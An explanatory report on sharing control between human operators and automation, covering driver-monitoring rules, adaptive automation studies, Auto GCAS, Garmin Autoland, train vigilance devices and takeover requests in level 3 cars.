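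### Older drivers and people with glasses

Most of these experiments tested young people. Nakagama and colleagues' volunteers had an average age of 20, Smith and colleagues' were 20 to 38, and nobody in Jeevanandam and Jain's experiment was over 33. These results can't show how well the methods would work on a driver of 82, who, even when fully alert, may have drooping eyelids or steer differently from a younger driver.

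Smith and colleagues also accepted only people who could read the screen without glasses, and most of their volunteers were white. Their results therefore don't show whether the eye tracking would work equally well through glasses or with darker skin.

Official tests can have the same gap. Under the EU's procedure for checking distraction warnings, test drivers by default wear no glasses, hat or mask and have no beard or moustache. Manufacturers may choose to include drivers with any of these. They must also supply evidence that the system works for a representative part of the population, but only within limits they themselves declare.

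### What the rules require

EU law requires warnings for drowsiness, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), and for distraction, under the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023).

| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | Steering or position in the lane | Direction of gaze |
| Switches on | Above 70 km/h | Above 20 km/h |
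| Must warn | At level 8 on the Karolinska scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") | After the driver looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
| Test | At least ten people, in a simulator or on the road | At least one person, looking at set points in the car |
| Numerical limit on false alarms | None | None |

A drowsiness system can pass if it catches, on average, just over 40% of the drowsy episodes in the test, or 35% if the test is on an open road. Manufacturers can instead show that it catches more than 20% for nearly all drivers. The Commission justified these modest targets by citing "the relative immaturity of existing technologies". A drowsiness alarm that sounded constantly would meet the numerical target, although both rules also tell manufacturers to minimise errors.

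The distraction rule also leaves gaps. Its limit of 3.5 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 97 metres, is well above the two seconds at which crash risk rises. The rule applies to a single long look downwards, so a driver who reads a phone for three seconds at a time and glances up in between may never trigger a warning. It also does not require a warning for a driver who stares out of a side window.

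The distraction warning has been compulsory in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Drivers can turn off both kinds of warning, but the warnings come back on the next time the car is started. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs records that in March 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation based on the EU's distraction rule, so other countries may follow.

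In 2021 the US Congress told NHTSA to require technology that detects impaired drivers without any action on their part and then prevents or limits their driving. The rule was due by November 2024. In February 2026 NHTSA reported that it had found no product on sale that could detect alcohol impairment both passively and accurately, and it gave no date for a rule.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block the mandate's funding, according to The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reports that a bill to repeal the mandate was still in committee. Safety ratings may get results sooner than the law. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates new cars, plans to include features that address impaired driving in the criteria for its top award by 2030.

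A false alarm in a European car makes an irritating noise, but in an American car it could leave a sober driver stranded, so American regulators have good reason to demand much greater accuracy.

### Privacy

A camera that can tell whether a driver is drowsy can also record where they look, who they are and what they do in the car. Drivers may reasonably worry about who will see the recording, particularly insurers, employers or the police. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the camera the most contentious part of the new rules and says privacy advocates are wary. n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) ("Cameras are now compulsory in new cars") reports that data protection advocates were satisfied and that the beeping annoyed testers.

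The EU's safeguards may explain why some advocates are satisfied. The distraction system can use a camera but must not identify the driver. It can keep only the data it needs to work, and must process that data in a closed system. The drowsiness system must be able to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. These limits apply to the required warning systems, so they don't stop a carmaker from adding another camera that recognises the driver, although EU data protection law would still apply.

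Wang and colleagues suggest that physiological sensors could protect privacy better than cameras. The sensors would not film the driver's face, but a record of the driver's heartbeat could reveal an illness that a video would not, so drivers might not consider them an improvement.

The American mandate raises a more serious concern, because a car that detects drunkenness could hold evidence of a crime. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it must settle before it can propose a rule. Deleting the data immediately would prevent its use against drivers, but would also make it harder for a driver the car had wrongly stopped to prove they were sober.

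Protecting drivers' privacy can also make the detector less accurate. The best personal baseline would come from days when the driver was rested, but a car can't select the right baseline without recognising its driver. Drivers could identify themselves, perhaps with a personal key, and the car could store only a few numbers about how each one normally blinks and steers. Drivers who refused would get more false alarms.

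## How can control be shifted to match the operator while the task goes on?

An estimate of an operator's skill or condition is useful only if the system has a rule for using it to divide control. The system can trade whole tasks with the operator, or the two can share control while the system adjusts how much weight each one's input gets.

### Blending two commands

When both act together, designers often use a weighted average:

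command = α × human's input + (1 − α) × machine's input

The *dominance factor*, α, is a number between 0 and 1. The human has full control when α is 1, and the machine has full control when α is 0. When a system switches directly between these extremes, this is called *trading control*.

To make the division follow the operator, designers let α depend on something they can measure. Suppose a surgeon is guiding a robotic instrument along a planned path, and the surgeon's share falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.3 as the average error rises from 2 mm to 10 mm (all invented numbers). For an error of e millimetres in that range,

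α = 0.8 − 0.0625(e − 2).

At an error of 6 mm, the surgeon's share is 0.55. If the surgeon's input is 10 mm/s and the machine's is 4 mm/s, the instrument moves at 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 = 7.3 mm/s.

A surgeon with a smaller share of control may still be able to produce the motion they want by moving the handle faster. For example, they can make the instrument move at 10 mm/s by moving the handle at 14.9 mm/s. Blending therefore works like soft protection unless the system also limits the input.

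Averaging also relies on the operator and the machine having roughly the same plan. Suppose a driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle while the machine steers 12 degrees right. With α at 0.55, the car goes almost straight ahead and hits the obstacle, although either plan would have avoided it.

Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, distinguish this kind of input mixing from *haptic shared control*, in which the human and the machine both apply force to the same wheel or handle. They argue that each should be able to perceive directly how the other is changing its intended action. With haptic control, a driver would feel the wheel pulling the wrong way, whereas with input mixing, the driver might first notice a disagreement when the car didn't turn. The same principle applies to slower decisions. For example, a brain-controlled wheelchair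 that chooses where to turn should announce its choice early enough for the user to overrule it.

### Matching the share to skill

Robotic surgery suits blending because a trainer and a trainee can hold separate handles that move the same instrument. The formula then combines the trainee's input with the trainer's instead of a machine's. *A Dual-user Teleoperation System with Online Authority Adjustment for Haptic Training* describes a system whose dominance factor can change during the lesson, manually or automatically. A later version calculated the factor from the trainee's performance relative to a virtual boundary.

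Shahbazi, Atashzar and colleagues (2014), in *An expertise-oriented training framework for robotics-assisted surgery*, measured the trainee against an expert doing the same task. They used fuzzy logic, which works with graded judgements such as "fairly skilled" instead of pass or fail. The result determined how much control the trainee had and whether the trainee felt a guiding force or the resistance of the tissue. Comparing trainees with an expert seems fairer than using a fixed standard, because a difficult operation should slow the expert too. But these experiments tested whether the systems worked as designed, not whether they produce better surgeons.

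A single skill score can hide important differences, since someone may move smoothly but inaccurately. Engineers tested a system that builds a skill profile instead. After users made three unaided attempts to steer a robot arm remotely along a drawn path, software estimated the probability p that they were skilled in each of several respects. It then set the guiding force for each skill to (1 − p) times its maximum, so a 90% chance of being skilled in one respect reduced the matching force to a tenth of its maximum.

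With this help, six beginners reduced their median error from 2.5 to 1.2 mm on one path and from 3.0 to 1.3 mm on another. Six people who had practised for a week received less force, and their performance didn't change significantly. The system helped beginners without restricting skilled users much. However, there was no comparison group that received full help regardless of skill, so the experiment can't show that tailoring the help works better than giving everyone the same amount.

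In *Assistive Control of Robot Arms via Adaptive Shared Autonomy*, Atan, Bharadwaj and Jiang (2024) adjusted the user's share of control at every step. Their software gave each keyboard command an "expertise factor".

| User's command | Expertise factor |
|---|---|
| Moves the arm closer to its goal, given within 0.1 seconds | 1 |
| Moves the arm closer, given more slowly | 0.75 |
| Doesn't move the arm closer, given within 0.1 seconds | 0.5 |
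| Doesn't move the arm closer, given more slowly | 0.25 |

The user's share of control was the average of this factor and a second number, which the software chose to bring the arm as close as possible to its goal. Three practised users and three beginners used the system to pick up objects in a simulation. The beginners' median time fell from 500 seconds without help to 240 with it, and the practised users' fell from 260 to 170 seconds. Atan and colleagues also tried giving the machine full control whenever a command didn't bring the arm closer to its goal. This helped the beginners but made the practised users slower than with no help, apparently because they found it confusing and resisted it.

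With only six people, these times are rough. The task was also unusually easy to automate, because the machine had the user's intended object as input and could have picked it up alone. In real work, a user may move away from the goal to get round an obstacle, or give a slow command out of care. The practised user whose run Atan and colleagues describe in detail lost authority as the arm approached the object, partly for responding slowly, although a careful person would slow down at that point.

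Automated help can add to an operator's workload. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared three groups who remotely controlled two robot arms with no help, fixed help, or help that adapted to the operator's emotional state. On the first task, average mental workload was 4.3 without help, 5.9 with fixed help and 6.2 with adaptive help. The paper attributes the extra workload to learning how the machine would intervene, so it might fade with practice. People with adaptive help felt less negative than those with fixed help, but people with no help felt best.

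### Switching whole tasks on and off

Research on passing whole tasks back and forth between operator and automation came largely from aviation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do several simulated flight tasks by hand while watching for failures in an automated engine monitor. They rarely noticed its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, this group detected significantly more of its failures.

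In one group everyone got the task back, and in another only those who had been monitoring poorly did. Both arrangements worked, so the experiment is good evidence for giving people regular turns at a task, but weaker evidence for measuring their performance to decide when they should have one.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes systems that shift control in response to critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, a model that predicts when people will struggle, or some combination of these. Critical events are easy to detect, but designers have to foresee them, and they don't show how a particular operator is coping. Measuring performance does show this, but often only after the operator has started making mistakes.

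Mental workload is an attractive trigger for shifting control. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* explains that workload rises when a task becomes more demanding or when the operator's capacity falls. A system that could measure workload accurately could therefore help a beginner or an exhausted expert without knowing why either was struggling.

In the 2009 experiment, 16 people supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot while answering messages and looking for changes on a map. In one condition, they identified the drone's targets themselves throughout each five-minute mission. In another, the computer took over that task halfway through. In the adaptive condition, the computer took over at that point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

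| Second half of the mission | No automation | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, out of 100 (rated for the whole mission) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues shows clearly that automation helped, but gives little evidence about whether it should adapt. They concluded that adaptive automation worked better than fixed automation, although the difference in correct answers wasn't significant. But the two kinds gave people almost identical help, because so many people fell below the threshold that the adaptive system switched on in 60 of its 64 missions, at the same point as the fixed system. Even if people had noticed every map change in the other four missions, that would have raised the average by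 less than four percentage points, and the actual difference in map changes noticed was 15 points. Something else must explain most of that difference, perhaps chance.

### Brain signals and random timing

Researchers have also tried to trigger automation before performance falls. In *Adaptive automation and cue invocation*, Trafton, Gartenberg and colleagues (2013) based the trigger on both critical events and eye movements, and people made fewer errors than with a deliberately inaccurate trigger. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes using brain activity to determine when air traffic controllers needed help. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system, tested on 14 people, that used brain activity and eye tracking to detect when controllers were losing vigilance.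 Overload and loss of vigilance may need opposite remedies, so a system that confused them could make the problem worse.

Comparing adaptive automation with no automation can't show whether the trigger works, because the help might be just as useful at any other time. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a cockpit guidance system, built on a large language model, that adapted to pilots' brain signals, and compared it with random guidance as well as a baseline. Pilots made 36% fewer errors with the adaptive system than in the baseline condition, but only 4% fewer than with random guidance, and the 4% difference was not significant. The guidance seems to have helped, but there is no good evidence that adapting it to brain signals made a difference.

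One reason may be that the brain measurements were poor. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) reports how a classifier rated 14 people's workload as a flying task got harder over five levels. It rated five people "low" at every level and two "high" at every level. Only one person went from "low" at the easiest level to "high" at the hardest, while three went from "high" to "low". Practice or early nerves could explain some of this, since everyone did the levels in the same order. But a system that followed these ratings would have given many people the wrong amount of help.

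Machine learning may produce better triggers for shifting control. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested software that learned when to automate parts of a NASA multitasking exercise. People rated their workload at 2.38 with this software, versus 2.71 and 2.99 with two alternatives. They also rated it best for trust and for how smoothly they worked with it. These ratings are encouraging, although lower perceived workload doesn't necessarily mean better performance.

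### Rapid switching and hidden weakness

If a machine takes over whenever the average error passes 6 mm, an operator whose error drifts between 5.8 and 6.2 mm will keep losing and regaining control. Separate thresholds for taking and returning control prevent this. If the machine takes over at 8 mm and gives control back only below 4 mm, the same operator keeps control throughout.

Even with separate thresholds, the machine's help changes the performance the system is measuring. Under the surgeon's blending rule, a trainee who would make an average error of 10 mm alone should get a 0.3 share of control. If the machine makes no errors and the remaining error is proportional to the trainee's share, that share leaves an error of 3 mm, so the rule raises the share to 0.74. The error then rises to 7.4 mm, and the share falls again. The share eventually settles at about 0.57, nearly twice what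 the trainee should have, because the error measured with help is smaller than the error the trainee would make alone.

The system can avoid this by evaluating the operator's input before blending it, as Atan and colleagues did. It can also test people with the help switched off, as in the path-following experiment. Unassisted tests work well for skill, which changes slowly, but a surgeon's fatigue could change several times between tests, and testing on a patient would be unacceptable.

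Limiting how fast α can change also makes the system steadier. If α can change by at most 0.05 a second, it takes ten seconds to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. That is fine for a driver who is gradually tiring but far too slow for one who has collapsed. A sensible compromise would be to let the machine take control quickly in an emergency but return it slowly.

Waiting for more evidence before shifting control can also help. In an experiment for NASA, Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had 18 students control water levels while watching gauges, a job that the computer could take over. The computer took over, or signalled that it should, when performance fell below a threshold. When performance also had to keep falling for two more screen updates, the average score rose from 1,377 to 1,577 points. Under this stricter rule,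 the students relied less on automation but caught slightly fewer gauge warnings.

### Surprise, dependence and gaming

Changing the level of automation can temporarily reduce performance, according to *What to Automate* (2013). One reason is that people lose track of who is doing what. In an earlier experiment with 17 students, Montgomery counted how often they responded to a gauge that the computer was already handling. They did so on 1.4% of screen updates when they controlled all the switching, 6.1% when the computer could take over the gauges, and 9.4% when it could also hand them back. A tone and a message announced every change the computer made, so announcements alone don't prevent this confusion.

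Help can also stop people from learning. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink cite evidence that physically guiding someone's movements doesn't help them learn and may even hinder them. A trainee who always feels a guiding force may learn to follow it instead of learning the movement. The usual remedy is to withdraw the help as the trainee improves. The skill-profile rule does this automatically by reducing the guiding force as the estimate of skill rises.

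Performance may get worse for a while each time the help is reduced, which is acceptable in a simulator but not always in an operating theatre. Withdrawing help also makes wrong estimates of skill more dangerous. In the path-following experiment, the software misclassified two of the 12 beginners as skilled users on the easier path, though it classified everyone correctly on the harder one. A trainer could reduce this risk by withdrawing help only after the trainee has done well on difficult tasks.

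Once people know how a system measures them, they may change their behaviour to get the amount of control they want. Under the scoring used by Atan and colleagues, a quick command that achieves nothing earns more authority than a slow one, so a user could gain control by tapping keys rapidly. Someone who wanted more help could perform badly on purpose. Montgomery's students had a mild incentive to keep control, because they earned no points for gauges that the computer handled. When they could choose, they kept most of that work for themselves. A measure such as an occasional hidden test would be harder to game, but also harder to justify to operators.

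Designers can look for some of these problems before anyone uses the system. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) treat the interaction as a game between the automation and a simplified model of the human, which software learns from a simulated driver. Another program then searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled human does. If none exists, designers must give the automation more powers or refine the model. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and a simulated driver may never do the strange things that real drivers do.

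### Should the human or the machine start the change?

The machine could decide when to shift control, since operators may be too busy or tired to ask for help, as Rouse's argument and the laboratory study of fatigued people suggested. The argument for letting operators decide is that they understand the situation better than the machine does and are less likely to be surprised by changes they have made themselves.

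Montgomery's first experiment found advantages for both operator-controlled and computer-controlled switching. Students who controlled the switching scored 1,714 points on average, compared with 1,367 under the lowest-scoring form of computer control. The gap was largely because students couldn't earn points while the computer handled the gauges. After Montgomery adjusted for this, the averages were almost identical, at 1,872 and 1,869. Students who controlled the switching made far fewer mistakes about who was in charge, but they caught only 86% of gauge warnings, compared with 95% under that form of computer control.

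The human and the computer can also share the authority to shift control. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which either one suggests a change and the other approves it. Similarly, in Montgomery's second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch and the student pressed the key. Students became confused about who was in charge less often than when the computer took over by itself. When the computer also waited for a continued decline in performance before signalling, they scored about as well as students who controlled everything.

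When an operator's condition changes gradually, as when a driver tires on a long journey, it seems best for the machine to suggest a shift in control and the operator to approve it. This fails when the operator is too overloaded or drowsy to respond, and it takes too long in an emergency. The machine may have to take control without the operator's agreement, but, like HAVEit, it should give control back only when the operator has clearly taken over.

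### Sharing control or trading it

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, turned their classroom debate into a paper. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter for trading, and Petermeijer for a position in between.

Abbink argues that drivers responsible for correcting the automation should keep their hands on the wheel and feel what the automation is doing, so that they learn its limits, stay involved and can correct it without switching it off. In one simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, but every driver whose car had been driving itself ran off.

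De Winter replies that sharing control brings little benefit in ordinary driving. On a narrow road, it reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane by only 1.3 cm, from 8.7 to 7.4 cm. They also drove faster, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, although reducing the guidance at high speed prevented this. The driver and the car may also steer against each other if one is trying to change lanes and the other is trying to stay in the lane.

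De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering to avoid a pedestrian. De Winter used its results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly 99% of the time and into oncoming traffic the other 1%.

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
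| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

Abbink thinks emergency systems don't belong in this comparison, because they act only at the last moment and drivers don't rely on them to drive the car. De Winter objects that this protects an argument by removing the counterexamples. The figures are a good reason not to make emergency steering depend on the driver's cooperation. But Abbink is right that they don't show how to divide control on an ordinary journey, because they don't measure how an hour of watching the automation affects a driver's alertness.

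Petermeijer thinks how control should be shifted depends mainly on the surroundings. On a simple road, the car can detect problems early enough to give the driver plenty of time to take over, so trading control works well. On a more complicated road, the automation's limits are harder to predict, and a driver who is already steering can correct it immediately. In the most complicated traffic, the driver may have to do everything. In a test-track study in which the automation steered too close to a parked car, drivers preferred sharing control to trading it, although they had to push against the wheel. But Petermeijer notes that there is little evidence that keeping drivers physically involved keeps them attentive.

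This compromise leaves out differences between drivers. Sharing control is of little use if the driver is too drowsy to correct the car, and trading control is riskier for someone who needs longer to take over. In *DEV*, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) propose a framework that considers the driver, the surroundings and the car together. They would adjust the automation gradually to give the driver time to adapt to each change.

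For a given level of traffic difficulty, they score how far the driver and the car each fall short of being able to do the whole job, from 0 to 1. They then calculate

combined shortfall = driver's shortfall + car's shortfall − 1.

If a tired driver can do 40% of the job and the car can do 50%, together they fall 10% short. No division of control would then be enough, so the car should stop safely.

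The formula assumes that the driver and the car cooperate perfectly and that each can make up for what the other lacks. The second assumption fails if low sun blinds both the driver and the camera. Halin and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the scores, and that the driver's involvement may fall as the car takes over more of the work.

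## What should the system do when the operator does not respond?

If a driver and a car together can't do the whole job, Halin and colleagues would have the car stop safely. An operator who doesn't respond is the extreme case of this. Systems in cars, trains and aircraft handle it in much the same order. The system detects that the operator has missed an expected action, gives a warning, and makes the warning more insistent if the operator still doesn't respond. It then takes control, brings the vehicle to a state where it can safely wait, and returns control when someone is able to take it.

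The safe state depends on the system. A train can stop on the track, because the signals keep other trains away. A car can stop too, but on a motorway another vehicle may hit it. An aircraft has to land first. The riskier the safe state is, the stronger the system's evidence should be that the operator can't act.

### Waiting until the last second

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, in which nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the US Air Force, which has used it since 2014.

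Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that the system finds the aircraft's position on a digital map of the terrain, predicts its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

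The system gives no countdown, and it waits until almost the last moment to act because pilots hate being interrupted. They had switched off earlier warning systems that gave too many false alarms. To find out how early was too early, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. These tests showed that an automatic recovery could start at most 1.5 seconds before the last point at which it could still avoid the ground. At 600 mph, an aircraft covers about 400 metres in that time, and all the errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre have to fit within that margin.

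Waiting also means the system doesn't have to work out what is wrong with the pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so. A pilot who is diving on purpose and paying attention will already have pulled up by then, so failing to pull up is evidence that something is wrong. This works only if the recovery is quick and reliable.

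Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the system's designers ranked preventing a crash third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that follow from this order. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or turn the system off. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or if one of its supporting subsystems has failed. It therefore leaves some dangerous parts of a flight unprotected, although Lyons and colleagues say that its design should prevent up to 98% of historical crashes.

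Pilots seem to accept a system that acts before telling them. Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers in a survey chose level 7 automation as the most they would be comfortable with. At that level the computer acts first and tells the pilot afterwards. The respondents worked on the system, so they may be more favourable than pilots in an ordinary squadron.

### How many pilots has it saved?

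The latest count is that the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) ("Israeli F-16s to get American system for preventing ground collisions"). Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same totals beside plans for 2019 and 2020, so the count may be several years old.

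What counts as a save is also disputed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in F-22s, whose version of the system uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. The Air Force counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, a disoriented pilot was descending towards the sea, heard the alert and recovered without the automatic manoeuvre. An alert would not have helped a pilot who had blacked out.

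Warnings alone don't seem to have been enough for fighters in general. Niedober and colleagues cite a 2005–06 US defence study that found the crash rate hadn't changed despite numerous ground warning systems. The US Navy will now install the automatic system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

A count of saves leaves out any crashes that the system helps cause. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, which helps pilots anticipate it. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could also use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, a test director warned that pilots "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch".

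### Landing without a pilot

Pulling the aircraft up is enough if the pilot wakes within seconds, but if the pilot of a small aircraft has a heart attack, another person or an automated system has to land it. Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. The Air Current reports that a pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and that it can also start by itself, for example after prolonged use of a mode that makes the aircraft descend when cabin pressure is low.

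Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure, and FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that, according to the chief executive of the company operating the aircraft, Autoland turned itself on. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it on. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

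AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. Autoland had therefore taken control from people who could still fly, while broadcasting automatic radio messages that the pilot was incapacitated. The mistake did little harm because the pilots could have switched Autoland off. Leaving it on was also reasonable, since lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement before they notice.

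The incident is good evidence that Autoland can land a real aircraft in an emergency. It is weaker evidence of how well the system recognises a pilot who has collapsed, because no pilot had collapsed.

### Vigilance devices in trains

Railways have long used a *dead man's* device to deal with unresponsive drivers. The driver must hold down a pedal or handle, and the train brakes if they let go. However, an unconscious driver can also hold it down. In 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, in Australia, collapsed at the controls, probably from a heart attack. The weight of the driver's legs kept the pedal down, and the train left the track at a bend, killing seven people.

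A *vigilance device* detects activity instead of steady pressure. EU rules for new trains require a warning, and then automatic braking, if the driver does not use the controls for a set time between 5 and 60 seconds. Holding the same control for more than 60 seconds counts as inactivity, so the driver at Waterfall would have triggered the brakes.

US rules make the interval shorter as the train goes faster. The interval in seconds is roughly

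2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour,

which gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. In both cases the train covers about two thirds of a mile before the alarm sounds, so the rule in effect limits how far a train may travel without a sign of life from its driver.

Using the throttle or horn usually resets the device's timer, so a busy driver doesn't also have to press a button to prove they are awake. But a driver with nothing else to do may learn to press the button out of habit while half asleep. The device can detect a collapsed driver much more easily than an inattentive one.

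### Cars that expect the driver to come back

Trains and Autoland take control from a person who may be unable to use it, while some cars hand control to a person who may not be ready. Inagaki (2015), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving*, considers this the dangerous kind of trading control, in which the machine decides to hand the task to the human.

Inagaki gives the example of a lane-keeping system that detects that the driver has almost stopped steering. It warns that it will switch off, to make the driver take the wheel. If the driver is drowsy and misses the warning, nobody is steering once the system switches off. UN rules for this kind of assistance have allowed a very similar design. The car must sound a warning within 30 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, and must switch the assistance off at most 30 seconds later.

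The problem is greatest at level 3 of the 0-to-5 scale for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. (This scale is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.) A level 3 car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person inside needn't watch the road but must take over when the car signals them to. Under SAE's 2016 definition, the automation was expected to disengage "an appropriate time" after the signal. Inagaki and Sheridan asked what would happen if the driver didn't respond.

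Even professionals find it difficult to take over control suddenly. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered from it.

### Four ways to ask

Inagaki and Sheridan compared four kinds of takeover request. Let p be the probability that the driver takes over. A successful takeover by the driver has benefit a, continued control by the car has benefit b, and having nobody in control costs c. The expected benefits are:

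- **Timed:** the car switches off after T seconds, whatever happens: pa − (1 − p)c
- **Confirmed:** the car switches off only when the driver has taken over: pa + (1 − p)b
- **Refusable:** the car switches off after T seconds unless the driver refuses, with probability v: pa + vb − (1 − p − v)c
- **Immediate:** the car switches off as it asks: p′a′ − (1 − p′)c

In the last formula, p′ and a′ are lower than p and a because the driver has hardly any time. The next table uses invented values: a = 100, b = 60, c = 1,000, p = 0.8, v = 0.05, p′ = 0.3 and a′ = 50.

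| Request | Level on the ten-step scale | If the driver says nothing | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5 | The car keeps control and heads for a safe stop | 92 |
| Refusable | 6 | Nobody is driving after T seconds | −67 |
| Timed | Baseline | Nobody is driving after T seconds | −120 |
| Immediate | 6.5 | Nobody is driving almost at once | −685 |

Inagaki (2018) gives the same order in a set of slides. The right to refuse is worth v(b + c), or 53 in this example, because it lets drivers who know they can't cope say so. With a timed request, they can only stay silent and lose the car's help.

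Inagaki and Sheridan conclude from this that level 3 is badly defined. The definition implies a timed request, which is irrational because better requests exist. A car that uses the best request doesn't fit level 3, because it handles the driver's failure to respond itself. It doesn't fit level 4 either, because a level 4 car doesn't depend on the driver to answer. They propose either adding a level for such a car or changing the definition of level 3 so that the car keeps control when the driver doesn't answer.

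The proof is less decisive than it sounds. It shows that the confirmed request is better whenever some control by the car is better than none, but the model more or less assumes that condition. The harder engineering question is how large b is. Inagaki's 2015 paper notes that the car requests help because it is about to reach its limits, so continuing means driving in conditions it can't properly handle. If snow has covered the cameras, b may be close to −c, and the wording of the request will hardly matter.

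The model also assumes that drivers respond equally often to the first three requests. People might respond less often if they know that the car can manage without them. This would matter little in the example, because the confirmed request would still have an expected benefit of 80 even if p fell to 0.5.

### Slowing down to gain time

The car can also begin to slow as soon as it alerts the driver to take over. A car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in ten seconds. If it slows gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it takes about 15 seconds to cover the same distance and is then travelling at about 38 km/h. This gives the driver about five more seconds to respond, and any crash will be less severe.

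Inagaki and Sheridan found one exception to this advice. If slowing down makes drivers more likely to take over, it helps with a timed request, because any driver is better than none. With a confirmed request, slowing down helps only if the driver would do better than the car (a greater than b), and it could make things worse if it encourages a confused driver to take over from a car that was driving adequately. They note that slowing down may also make the takeover smoother, which would weaken the exception.

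### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 has largely adopted the confirmed request, though carmakers still call the cars it covers level 3. If the driver doesn't respond for at least ten seconds, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may start sooner if there is a severe fault. Basic systems stop in their own lane, but later amendments let more capable ones change lanes during the manoeuvre.

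UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, gives similar protection to drivers who must watch the road all the time. It covers systems that steer and control speed together, and requires the car to stop if the driver still has not responded after a series of warnings. Older steering assistance falls under the weaker rule that lets it switch off instead.

| System | What sets it off | Time allowed | Safe state |
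|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Predicted path meets the ground | Until at most 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment | Flying clear of the ground |
| Autoland | A button, or prolonged emergency descent | None after the button | Stopped on a runway |
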